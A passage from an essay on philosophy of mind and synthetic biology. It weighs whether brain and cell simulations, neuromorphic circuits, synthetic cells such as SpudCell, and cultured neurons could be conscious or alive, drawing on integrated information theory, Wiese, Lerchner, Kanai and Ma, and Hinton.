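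*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), which Tononi co-wrote, applies the theory to a small system and a computer that simulates it. The simulated system has four units, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off. The computer also consists of on/off units and stores a program that makes it functionally equivalent to the simulated system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting values in ibits, the theory's unit of integrated information. The simulated system has 391.25 ibits and the computer has under 6, although the computer has 117 units.

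*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains why the theory gives computers such low values. A computer would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure rather than form one causal entity, and different software would not change this. Findlay and colleagues likewise found that their conclusion doesn't depend on what the simulated system does.

They conclude that two systems can do the same things without having the same experience, and therefore that a computer could simulate human behaviour without human experience, possibly even if it simulated the brain's neurons. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch had already denied that a digitally simulated brain would be conscious, even if the simulation were flawless. But nobody can check this by calculating the values for a laptop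 and a brain, because the number of ways to divide a system into two groups grows too quickly with its size. There are 7 ways to divide four units, but about 8 × 10^34 ways to divide 117.

Under the theory, a silicon brain would be conscious if its parts affected one another much as neurons do. The objection to the computer is therefore about its wiring, not its lack of living material.

The result for the 117-unit computer follows from the theory but isn't evidence for it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a network without feedback loops can compute any input-output function. So if the theory is true, an unconscious system could do everything a conscious one does, including talking about its experiences. No test of behaviour could then show that the theory is right about the computer.

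The same paper recounts that Chalmers asked online why an ordinary computer couldn't be conscious, since it can implement probabilistic automata with high integrated information. These automata are abstract machines whose next state depends partly on chance, and integrated information theory uses them to describe systems. The theory's answer is that integrated information belongs to the physical parts and their connections, not to an automaton they implement at a higher level. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) adds that exclusion confines the computer's integrated information to individual logic gates, so an exact brain simulation has a value of about zero.

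This answer depends on treating the hardware elements as the units. Kanai and Ma object that this choice comes from outside the system. They suggest that a unit could be a combination of hardware elements, which might capture the computer's own organization better than a single gate does. They also question exclusion, since a system might be conscious at more than one level of detail. Neither point shows the computer is conscious, but both show that the low value depends on disputed rules as well as the wiring.

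### Wiese's argument from causal flow

The philosopher Wanja Wiese has a different objection to the same kind of computer. He starts from the free energy principle, which Seth also uses. Wiese and Friston (2021) distinguished conscious systems from systems that perform the associated computations but only simulate a conscious being. In 2024 Wiese proposed a way to tell the two apart.

Wiese assumes that certain computations accompany consciousness in living organisms, and he allows that a computer could perform them too. He then looks for other features that conscious organisms share. Their computations depend closely on their individual bodies, use little energy, and help to keep the organism in existence. Wiese doubts that the first two features are necessary for consciousness, because conscious animals have very different bodies and it is hard to see why a system would have to be efficient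 to feel something.

The contribution to staying in existence is a more serious candidate. All About Industries' *Is Artificial Intelligence Already Conscious?* describes Wiese's comparison with a computer that simulates the regulation of body temperature and blood sugar but regulates neither. Still, Wiese thinks that requiring this contribution for consciousness may be too strong, because then we could not be conscious if our world were a computer simulation.

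He puts more weight on another feature, which he calls causal flow. An organism's internal states affect its senses and muscles, which connect it with the world. In a conventional computer that simulates an organism, the numbers representing its brain, senses and surroundings are all in memory, and none can affect another except through the processor. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2024), a brain has no such separation between memory and processor, so the causal connections between its areas take a different form.

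Wiese uses a thought experiment to explain why this might matter. In principle, a surgeon could disconnect a person's brain from the body and connect it to a robot or a virtual world, even if chips had replaced all its neurons. But if one computer simulates both a brain and its surroundings, no separate piece of hardware is the brain, so nobody could unplug it and install it in a robot. Someone could copy the program into the robot's computer, but the original hardware would stay behind.

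One could reply that copying the program is enough, and Wiese admits that he has no decisive answer. His test also seems to depend on how engineers package the machine. If they ran the modelled brain and the modelled surroundings on two separate conventional computers connected by a cable, they could unplug the brain's computer and move it to a robot in one piece. Inside that computer, however, any two modelled neurons would still interact only through the processor.

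Even in a real brain, A affects B "directly" only in a loose sense, because a synapse lies between them. The relevant difference is that a synapse connects one pair of neurons, while a processor handles the interactions between every pair. This is a real difference in causal structure, but Wiese presents it only as a plausible candidate for one that matters to consciousness.

### Whether a rock implements a brain model

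People who raise these objections accept that the computer performs the brain model's computation. In 1988 Putnam argued that performing it is trivial, because under a loose enough definition of implementation, every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton.

The three-part automaton from earlier goes through the states 000, 100, 110, 111, 011 and 001, then returns to 000. A rock in the sun warms from 20.0 to 20.6 degrees, by a tenth of a degree each minute. If 20.0 stands for 000, 20.1 for 100, and so on, with 20.6 standing for 000 again, the rock goes through the same states in the same order. With finer measurements and a longer code, it would go through the states of a modelled brain with a headache. If going through the states under some code were enough for consciousness, the rock would have a headache, and under another code it would have a different experience. Searle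 makes the same point when he claims that his wall implements a word processor.

Chalmers's account of implementation rules out this code because no temperature of the rock stands for 010 or 101, the two unused states that lead to each other. Someone could extend the code by letting 30.0 and 30.2 stand for 010 and 30.1 stand for 101, since a rock that started at 30.0 in strong enough sun would pass through those temperatures too. The rock would still not meet Chalmers's conditions, because he requires a separate part for each of the three digits and the rock's temperature is a single quantity.

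A computer running a brain model has a much stronger claim to the brain's causal structure than the rock does. It stores the modelled neurons' values in different places, and it would have responded correctly if its inputs had been different. But the triviality argument shows that computational functionalists cannot rely on just any correspondence between physical and computational states. They need some limit on what an interpreter can contribute to that correspondence.

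### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner thinks no such limit can remove computation's need for an interpreter. *The Abstraction Fallacy* distinguishes two things that happen when a computer stores a 1. Physically, a transistor settles at a stable voltage, say 5 volts. Someone also has to treat that voltage as a symbol from a finite alphabet. Lerchner calls this interpreter a "mapmaker" and argues that only a being with experiences can be one.

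He illustrates this with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series represents a melody, the same melody played backwards or a stream of share prices. Nothing about the voltages makes one reading correct, so he concludes that the device performs no particular computation until somebody supplies a key. If computation requires a being with experiences, it cannot be what produces experience in the first place.

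Lerchner argues that adding cameras and robotic arms would not help, because the robot's controller would still only manipulate symbols. He compares the controller to a weather model, which does not become an atmosphere when it receives atmospheric data from live instruments.

The blog post *Computation Enables Action* objects that nothing about biological brains is magical. Lerchner can agree, since he thinks a machine could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution. The earlier objection about the water tanks is stronger. It also applies to the melody, because the device's states cause one another in the same way under every key.

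Lerchner also says that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts makes no difference to the computation because the mapmaker has assigned both voltages to the same symbol. But the next transistor responds to both voltages in the same way, so the grouping reflects how the circuit behaves as well as how the mapmaker assigned the symbols.

His remaining argument is that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But a channel in a neuron's membrane also opens because of a voltage. If pain can still be a physical process in the brain, the behaviour of a single gate doesn't show that it couldn't be one in a computer.

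Lerchner replies that if a chip did have experiences, it would have them because of its material, whichever algorithm it ran. This doesn't follow, because loading another program puts the chip into different physical states, which have different effects. A brain that is conscious when awake may lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. Similarly, some processes in a chip might be conscious and others not. To rule them all out, Lerchner needs an account of which physical processes produce experience, but he claims that we can settle the matter without a complete theory of consciousness.

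### What Kanai and Ma require of a simulation

Kanai and Ma accept the part of Lerchner's complaint that says an observer's labels cannot make a machine conscious. They define four relations between a machine and what it models. Three are simulation, implementation and duplication, in much the same senses as before. The fourth, intrinsic realization, is implementation with the added condition that each group of physical states that counts as one computational state must make a real difference to how the machine behaves.

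Two voltages that have the same effect on the next transistor form such a group, but a list of temperatures chosen to make a rock follow a program does not. Kanai and Ma think that if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realization.

They also require the machine to match the target's inner workings, not only its outputs. Their example has two variables, x and y, each 0 or 1, and one input u. One can picture it as a lamp that is on when x is 1, with a button that makes u equal to 1 for one step. The rules are

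x′ = y, y′ = x ⊕ u,

where x ⊕ u is 1 if exactly one of x and u is 1. Suppose both variables start at 0. If someone presses the button once, the pair (x, y) goes from 00 to 01, then 10, then 01 again, and the lamp keeps blinking. Another press while the lamp is lit returns both variables to 0 and stops the blinking. A press while it is dark between blinks makes both variables 1, and the lamp stays on.

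Engineers could build this lamp with two memory cells that it overwrites at every step. They could instead use a new pair of components for each step, with signals running only forward. Or they could store a table of the lamp's state after every possible series of presses, which would take over a million entries for 20 steps. All these lamps would behave the same way for as long as they ran.

Their inner workings differ, though. Holding y at 1 keeps the lamp lit from the next step onwards, whatever anyone does with the button. An engineer can hold y at 1 in the version with two memory cells by fixing one cell. In the forward-running version, she has to fix a different component for every step, and no part of the table plays the role of y. By Kanai and Ma's standard, only the version with two memory cells fully matches the target.

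Their main result is conditional. Let K be a system's inner organization in this sense, and let Q be some property of its consciousness. If Q depends only on K, then

K(machine) = K(brain) implies Q(machine) = Q(brain).

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. They don't claim that consciousness depends only on K, or that any present computer has a brain's K. They use the result to support their demand that critics name a structure the simulation lacks, and add that critics must explain why consciousness requires it.

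This demand is reasonable, and some critics have partly met it by naming a structure. Findlay and colleagues name an integrated cause-effect structure, and Wiese names a direct causal flow. Explaining why consciousness requires these structures is harder. But those who think simulations can be conscious must also say what structure consciousness depends on and show that a computer has it.

### Whether an ordinary processor meets the condition

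Kanai and Ma leave open whether a conventional computer could meet their condition. The fly model gives a way to examine this question, whether or not a fly is conscious.

There is some reason to think that a computer running a brain model has the brain's causal structure. Suppose an engineer changes the stored voltage of neuron B from −52 to −44. The program will treat B as having fired and change the inputs of the neurons that B contacts, much as a jolt of electricity to the real B would affect its neighbours. The stored number therefore affects what the computer does next. The values at the end of one time step, together with any input, also determine the values at the end of the next. In the lamp case, Kanai and Ma explicitly allow clock-controlled memory cells.

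The modelled neurons share a processor, so a fault in its adding circuit could distort every neuron's voltage, every synapse's effect and the program's record of time. No single part of a fly's brain has such a role. Halfway through a time step, the computer has also updated some neurons and not others, a state the modelled brain never enters. Kanai and Ma require the possible interventions on the machine to match those on the brain one to one. The match fails if interventions on the processor count, but it may succeed if only interventions on the contents of memory between time steps count.

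They try to limit the comparison to "admissible" interventions, those that belong to the system's own organization. But the adding circuit clearly belongs to the computer's organization. To leave it out, they need a rule for choosing the right level of detail, and they admit they don't have one. Integrated information theory does have a rule, exclusion, but as its supporters apply it, the computer doesn't meet the condition. So no one has shown that the condition is met, and whether it can be met depends on which level of detail matters to consciousness.

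Idle parts raise a related difficulty. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked why machinery that is idle throughout an experience should matter to it merely because it would have acted in other circumstances. Kanai and Ma answer that a part counts only if it is active in producing the current state. This excludes backup machinery added to a recording, but it seems to exclude too much. If a modelled neuron never fires, its list of contacts is idle, but so are the synapses of a real neuron that stays silent, and those surely belong to the brain's organization.

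Today's fly model also falls short because it omits learning and most of what neurons do, so its organization matches the fly's only roughly. Kanai and Ma have a version of their result for approximate matches. If the two organizations differ by less than ε, and a difference in organization never produces more than L times as much difference in consciousness, then the difference in consciousness is less than Lε. But nobody knows L, and there is no agreed way to measure ε, so nobody can say whether the model's omissions are minor.

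Chandaria and colleagues show how much a judgement about consciousness can depend on the level of detail. They sorted theories of consciousness by the level each considers critical, from outward behaviour down to physical causal structure and beyond, and combined them in a statistical model. When they applied it to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. The weight given to each level mattered as much as the reading of the evidence. They warn that these figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is to assumptions.

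### The same objections applied to a modelled cell

Integrated information theory implies that the modelled brain isn't conscious, but it doesn't settle whether the modelled cell is alive. If the Illinois model and a brain model ran on the same graphics processors, both would have a low value of integrated information because the hardware is fragmented. The cell model could still be alive, since a real bacterium is alive whatever its value. *Life as Plasmas* notes that the theory doesn't require a system to be precarious, meaning that it would fall apart without constant activity. Under the theory, a silicon brain could therefore be conscious without being alive.

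Neither program meets Wiese's causal-flow condition. In the Illinois model, a modelled enzyme and a modelled sugar molecule affect each other only through a processor. The hypothetical machine with one electronic part for each tiny cube of the cell would avoid this problem, because neighbouring parts would act on each other directly. It would still not build its own body, so it would not be alive by Boden's definition. A brain built in the same way would meet the causal-flow condition, so Wiese's argument would not rule out its being conscious.

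Lerchner treats modelled cells and modelled brains alike. His biological example is a graphics processor that simulates photosynthesis perfectly but makes no glucose. The example is convincing without his mapmaker argument about interpretation, because a chemist can check for glucose. There is no such check for a modelled brain, so Lerchner has to rely on that argument.

If life depends on more than organization, Kanai and Ma's result has different implications for modelled cells and modelled brains. Someone who denies that the modelled cell is alive can easily meet their demand to name what is missing, because the model takes in no matter and builds no body out of it. Nearly everyone would accept that this matters to life. The exceptions are people who think life is a pattern, and they would still have to show that the computer realizes the pattern even though the modelled parts share a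 processor. Critics have named several structures that they think consciousness requires and a modelled brain lacks, but none of these proposals has comparable support.

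## Building the physical system instead of modelling it

Someone who thinks a modelled cell lacks something physical can try to build a cell instead. Biologists have worked towards this for decades, using real DNA, proteins and membranes. Engineers and neuroscientists have taken smaller steps towards building a brain, using circuits that behave like neurons and living neurons on electrodes. These systems lie between a program and an exact copy of a cell or brain, and people with different views would start to count them as alive or conscious at different points in that range.

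### Chemistry that does some of what a cell does

Some chemical systems carry out a few of a cell's processes. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and membrane biosynthesis* describes small membrane bubbles that contain DNA for six proteins, read and copy that DNA, and make more membrane. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* lists three things that basic cellular life seems to need: a membrane whose contents make more membrane, a template that carries information and can replicate, and a metabolic cycle that produces the cell's molecules.

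When one of these bubbles makes a lipid, it adds a physical molecule to the test tube, which running the Illinois model cannot do. But researchers supply the bubbles with ready-made machinery for building proteins, a mixture of purified parts called PURE. According to *PURE makes PURE*, the mixture must regenerate its own large molecules to count as self-producing, but it may receive small ones, such as amino acids, from outside. This is a sensible standard, since a bacterium also takes in sugar but makes its own ribosomes.

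Ribosomes are the hardest part to build. The larger half of a bacterial ribosome has 35 components, according to *Autonomous Biogenesis of Early and Late Assembly Intermediates*. When the PURE mixture makes dozens of proteins at once, each reaches only a small fraction of a micromole per litre after about an hour. Biologists who assemble ribosomes from purified parts normally use around a micromole per litre, so the new proteins are too dilute to assemble.

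### SpudCell

In July 2026 Kate Adamala's team at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a membrane bubble with about 90,000 base pairs of DNA on seven circles. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) calls it the strongest demonstration yet that people could make life from non-living matter. Researchers feed SpudCell with other bubbles that contain sugar, lipids, enzymes and ribosomes from the bacterium *E. coli*. A protein encoded in its DNA makes these bubbles fuse with it, which makes it grow. It divides when other proteins crowd onto its membrane until the membrane bends and splits.

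The title of the University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) overstates what the experiments showed. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *« SpudCell », quand la cellule devient un système d’ingénierie* reports that the researchers divided the cells mechanically, by extrusion, in the experiments lasting several generations, and separately demonstrated division by the cell's own proteins. The physicist Cees Dekker, who is unconvinced by the study, says that only one of SpudCell's 36 genes was active during the experiments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بعد نجاح تخليق خلية شبه حية... ماذا يخبئ المستقبل؟*. The article also reports that the journal *Cell* rejected the paper and that another journal is reviewing it.

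SpudCell takes about 12 hours per generation and keeps going for about five, as Hunt (2026), in *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch*, reports. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* gives two possible reasons why it then falters. The borrowed ribosomes deteriorate, and division may also spread them too thinly, which is what would happen to a bacterium with artificial enzymes it could not make. The cells also lose DNA. After five generations only about 30 percent of them have all seven circles. If the same fraction f of cells kept the full set at every division, then

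f⁵ = 0.30, so f ≈ 0.79,

and after ten generations only 9 percent would have it.

Adamala says in Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* that SpudCells are "obviously not living". Quanta Magazine agrees that they are not alive "by any definition", which is nearly right. SpudCell has no genes for metabolism, so it fails Boden's definition, and it is not autopoietic because most of its membrane is supplied ready-made. It also can't yet evolve by itself, because the enzyme that copies its DNA makes too few errors to provide useful variation. The researchers had to supply the variation by giving some cells a genetic change that made them produce more of the fusion protein. After five generations, these cells had outcompeted the original ones. SpudCell might qualify as alive, but only under an undemanding list of typical features, such as growing and dividing.

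The Illinois model represents far more of a cell than SpudCell contains, including a metabolism. SpudCell is still closer to being alive because it physically joins amino acids into proteins and takes in lipids, though it does both badly.

### Cells with synthesized genomes

In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesized the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides* and put it into a cell of a related species, *M. capricolum*. The cell began to follow the new genome, and its descendants were *M. mycoides*. In 2016 the institute produced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a much smaller synthetic genome. JCVI-syn3A, the bacterium in the Illinois model, is a version of JCVI-syn3.0 with a slightly larger genome, so the same artificial organism exists both as a software model and as a physical cell.

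The cells in the dish are alive by all the definitions considered so far, because they feed, grow, repair themselves and evolve. In *Adaptive evolution of a minimal organism with a synthetic genome* (Sandberg, Wise and colleagues, 2023), ten populations of a strain derived from JCVI-syn3.0 multiplied for several hundred generations. They picked up an average of eight mutations each and grew over 15 percent faster. But chemists made only the DNA, and the first cell's membrane, ribosomes and enzymes came from a living bacterium.

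In March 2026, Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues at the institute claimed to have removed this limitation in *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*. They treated *M. capricolum* cells with a drug that binds the strands of their DNA together, which stopped the cells from copying it. The treatment reduced the number of cells that could form a colony about a millionfold. The researchers then inserted a synthetic genome, and an average of 25 cells per experiment began to grow and divide under its control. Cells given the same treatment could not take up and copy a small circle of DNA, which suggests that the new genomes had entered cells whose own replication no longer worked.

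Seidel and colleagues describe the result as the first living synthetic bacterial cell made from non-living parts. That claim depends on what "dead" means. They define a dead cell as one that has lost the capacity to replicate, but they chose the dose so that the cell could still read DNA and make proteins, and they say that its membrane and metabolism still worked. Such a cell is very similar to the sterile bacterium, which cannot divide but is clearly alive. By Boden's definition, the treated cells were dying rather than dead, and the new genome rescued them.

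By 2026, nobody had assembled a living cell entirely from non-living parts. If somebody did, or made an exact copy of an existing bacterium, the result would be alive on nearly every view. The only exception is the view that a living thing must have living ancestors. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect copies of an unknown state, so "exact" has to mean exact down to some level, such as the kind and position of every molecule. Such a copy would take in sugar and divide as the original does.

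### Circuits that behave like neurons

In the fly model, a processor calculates how each neuron's voltage fades. An electrical circuit can have a voltage that fades in the same way. If a capacitor of 1 nanofarad leaks through a resistor of 20 million ohms, its time constant is

RC = 20,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.02 seconds,

the same 20 milliseconds as in the fly model. The circuit and the modelled neuron obey the same equation, but the capacitor has an actual voltage, while the program stores a number that stands for one.

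The engineer Carver Mead began building "neuromorphic" circuits of this kind in the 1980s. He ran transistors at very low voltages, where a small rise in voltage multiplies the current, much as a small rise in a neuron's voltage multiplies the number of open channels in its membrane. Engineers now also use "neuromorphic" for digital chips, such as Intel's Loihi, which store voltages as numbers and so resemble the software model more than they resemble Mead's circuits. Even analogue chips often send their spikes along shared digital wiring, because they don't have room for a separate wire for every synapse.

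Suppose engineers overcame this and built a whole brain from analogue circuits, with one circuit per neuron and one connection per synapse. A computational functionalist would see no important change, since she would already have considered a good enough program conscious. A supporter of integrated information theory would have denied that the program was conscious, but could accept that the machine was, because its circuits would act on one another much as neurons do. The machine would also meet Wiese's causal-flow condition. Harnad would ask whether the circuits had whatever physical process produces feeling.

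On Seth's favoured view, the machine would not be conscious because it makes none of its own parts. For the same reason, it would not be alive by Boden's definition. So a supporter of integrated information theory would change her verdict on consciousness when moving from the program to the machine, even though the machine is no more alive.

### Living neurons joined to a computer

A culture of neurons can be alive without any good evidence that it is conscious. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and the neurons' firing moved the paddle. The culture received a short, regular signal after a hit and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss. The experimenters based this design on the free energy principle and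 expected the neurons to change their activity in ways that made their input more predictable. Within about five minutes of play, the rallies were getting longer.

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Its definition of sentience requires only that a system respond to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The definition doesn't include feeling, so a thermostat that adjusted its own settings might meet it. Other researchers objected to the paper's use of the word.

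The neurons are alive. Technicians supply sugar and amino acids, and the neurons use these to make their own proteins, ribosomes and membranes, which SpudCell can't do. A biological naturalist therefore has no objection to what the culture is made of, but she doesn't have to call the culture conscious. A computational functionalist would ask whether the culture performs the right computation, and playing Pong badly is little evidence that it does.

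An exact copy of a person's brain, in a body that supplied it with blood, would be both alive and conscious on nearly every view discussed here. Functionalists would point to its organization and biological naturalists to its metabolism. Systems that fall short of such a copy might be only conscious or only alive, depending on the view. A functionalist could consider a software model conscious even though it isn't alive. A biological naturalist would consider cultured neurons alive, but possibly not conscious until they formed something much more like a whole brain.

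### Mortal computation

The analogue brain would also differ from a program in a way that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). A neural network on an ordinary computer stores what it has learned as numbers called weights. Anyone can copy the weights to another machine, so the knowledge survives if the first machine breaks. Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal. It requires chips that behave identically, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of power.

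Analogue hardware can do some calculations in fewer steps than digital hardware. Suppose a circuit has to multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. If the inputs are voltages of 0.2 and 0.5 volts and the weights are conductances of 3 and 4 microsiemens, the currents are 0.6 and 2.0 microamps. These currents combine into 2.6 microamps where the two wires join, so the circuit needs no separate step for addition.

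But a second chip from the same factory might have conductances of 3.3 and 3.6 at the same settings, and would then give 2.46 microamps. Hinton proposes letting each chip learn with its own irregularities instead of trying to remove them. The settings it learns will work properly only on that chip, so what it has learned is lost when the chip breaks, which is why this is called *mortal* computation. Another chip can still learn to give similar answers by training on the first chip's outputs, but its settings will be different.

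Hinton proposed mortal computers to save energy, and he does not claim that they would be conscious. A computer also doesn't have to be alive to be mortal in his sense. An analogue chip doesn't repair itself or build its own parts, and it is mortal only because nobody can move its knowledge intact to other hardware.

Even if a brain's computation is mortal, a program might still be able to perform it. If engineers measured the second chip's conductances, a program could use them to calculate that the chip gives 2.46 microamps. Doing this for every synapse in a brain would be much harder, but mortality only prevents people from copying the settings while ignoring the device, so they could still model both together.

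### Whether these proposals name a material

Mortal computation does not depend on any particular material. Learned settings could fit one device too closely to be moved to another device, whether the first was made of silicon, proteins or water pipes. Hinton describes a relation between the settings and the device, which is a kind of organization.

Chandaria and colleagues (2026) also treat organization as basic. They distinguish five levels of description on which consciousness might depend: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. A software model could match a brain in behaviour and computation. The imagined analogue brain would also come closer to matching its causal structure, and matching the organism might require a metabolism. Their framework therefore allows that the body may matter without assuming that carbon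 chemistry is necessary.

This framework has no separate level for theories that tie consciousness to a particular substrate. It treats them as limits on what can realize the other levels. Cao's argument about nitric oxide fits this well, since she holds that material matters because very few materials can do everything a neuron does. The framework fits less well with the view that two systems could be organized identically at every level and still differ in experience because of their material. Chandaria and colleagues assume that experience depends on organization, so their five levels can't be used as evidence against that view. Seth is one of the 14 co-authors, although the paper notes that they do not all share every view in it.

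Witte (2026), in *Computation as Organisation*, connects computation even more closely with the physical processes that keep a system going. On this account, a system computes when it preserves or restores certain relations among its parts over time. In symbols,

R(t + Δt) = Φ(R(t); G, E), with I(R(t + Δt)) ≈ I(R(t)).

Here R is the system's state, G is the set of constraints on how it can change, E is the flow of energy that maintains those constraints, and I specifies the relations that must persist. The rule Φ gives the next state. For example, when a bacterium repairs a damaged membrane, most of its molecules may have moved or changed, but its inside stays separate from the outside. The system's computation ends when it can no longer restore such relations.

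Biological naturalists may find Witte's account attractive, but it explicitly gives life no special status and allows non-living systems to compute, at least briefly or locally. Even a laptop may qualify, since it uses energy to keep refreshing its memory. So in this account, too, what matters is a system's organization rather than its material, and the required organization is fairly common. The account is a theory of computation, and it would take another argument to show that experience depends on this kind of organization.

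### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One could object that no real line separates a model from a copy. Modellers can keep adding detail, from concentrations to molecules to atoms, and a model that left nothing out would seem to be a copy.

Adding detail to a program never produces a lipid. Even if the Illinois team represented every atom in the bacterium, the amount of sugar in the dish would stay the same. SpudCell lacks most of what a bacterium has, but it does take in matter. To turn the Illinois model into something with a metabolism, the team would have to connect it to equipment that made real membranes and proteins. The metabolism would come from the equipment, which a much cruder program could control.

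The objection is stronger when applied to physical systems. Adamala told Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) that "life is not binary" and that there is no clear line. Her team could give SpudCell genes for its own ribosomes, then for making lipids, then for extracting energy from sugar, and people would probably disagree about when it came to life. Their disagreement would not make the finished cell any less alive or the present SpudCell any more so.

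The analogue neuron is also partway between a model and a copy. It has a real voltage and a real current, but electrons carry the current instead of ions, and no pumps maintain the voltage. Whether it is any closer to consciousness than a program depends on which of these features matters. A functionalist would say that replacing the electrons with ions adds nothing. Someone who thinks that experience requires a cell's continual work to stay alive would say that the circuit, despite its real voltage, lacks that work just as the program does.
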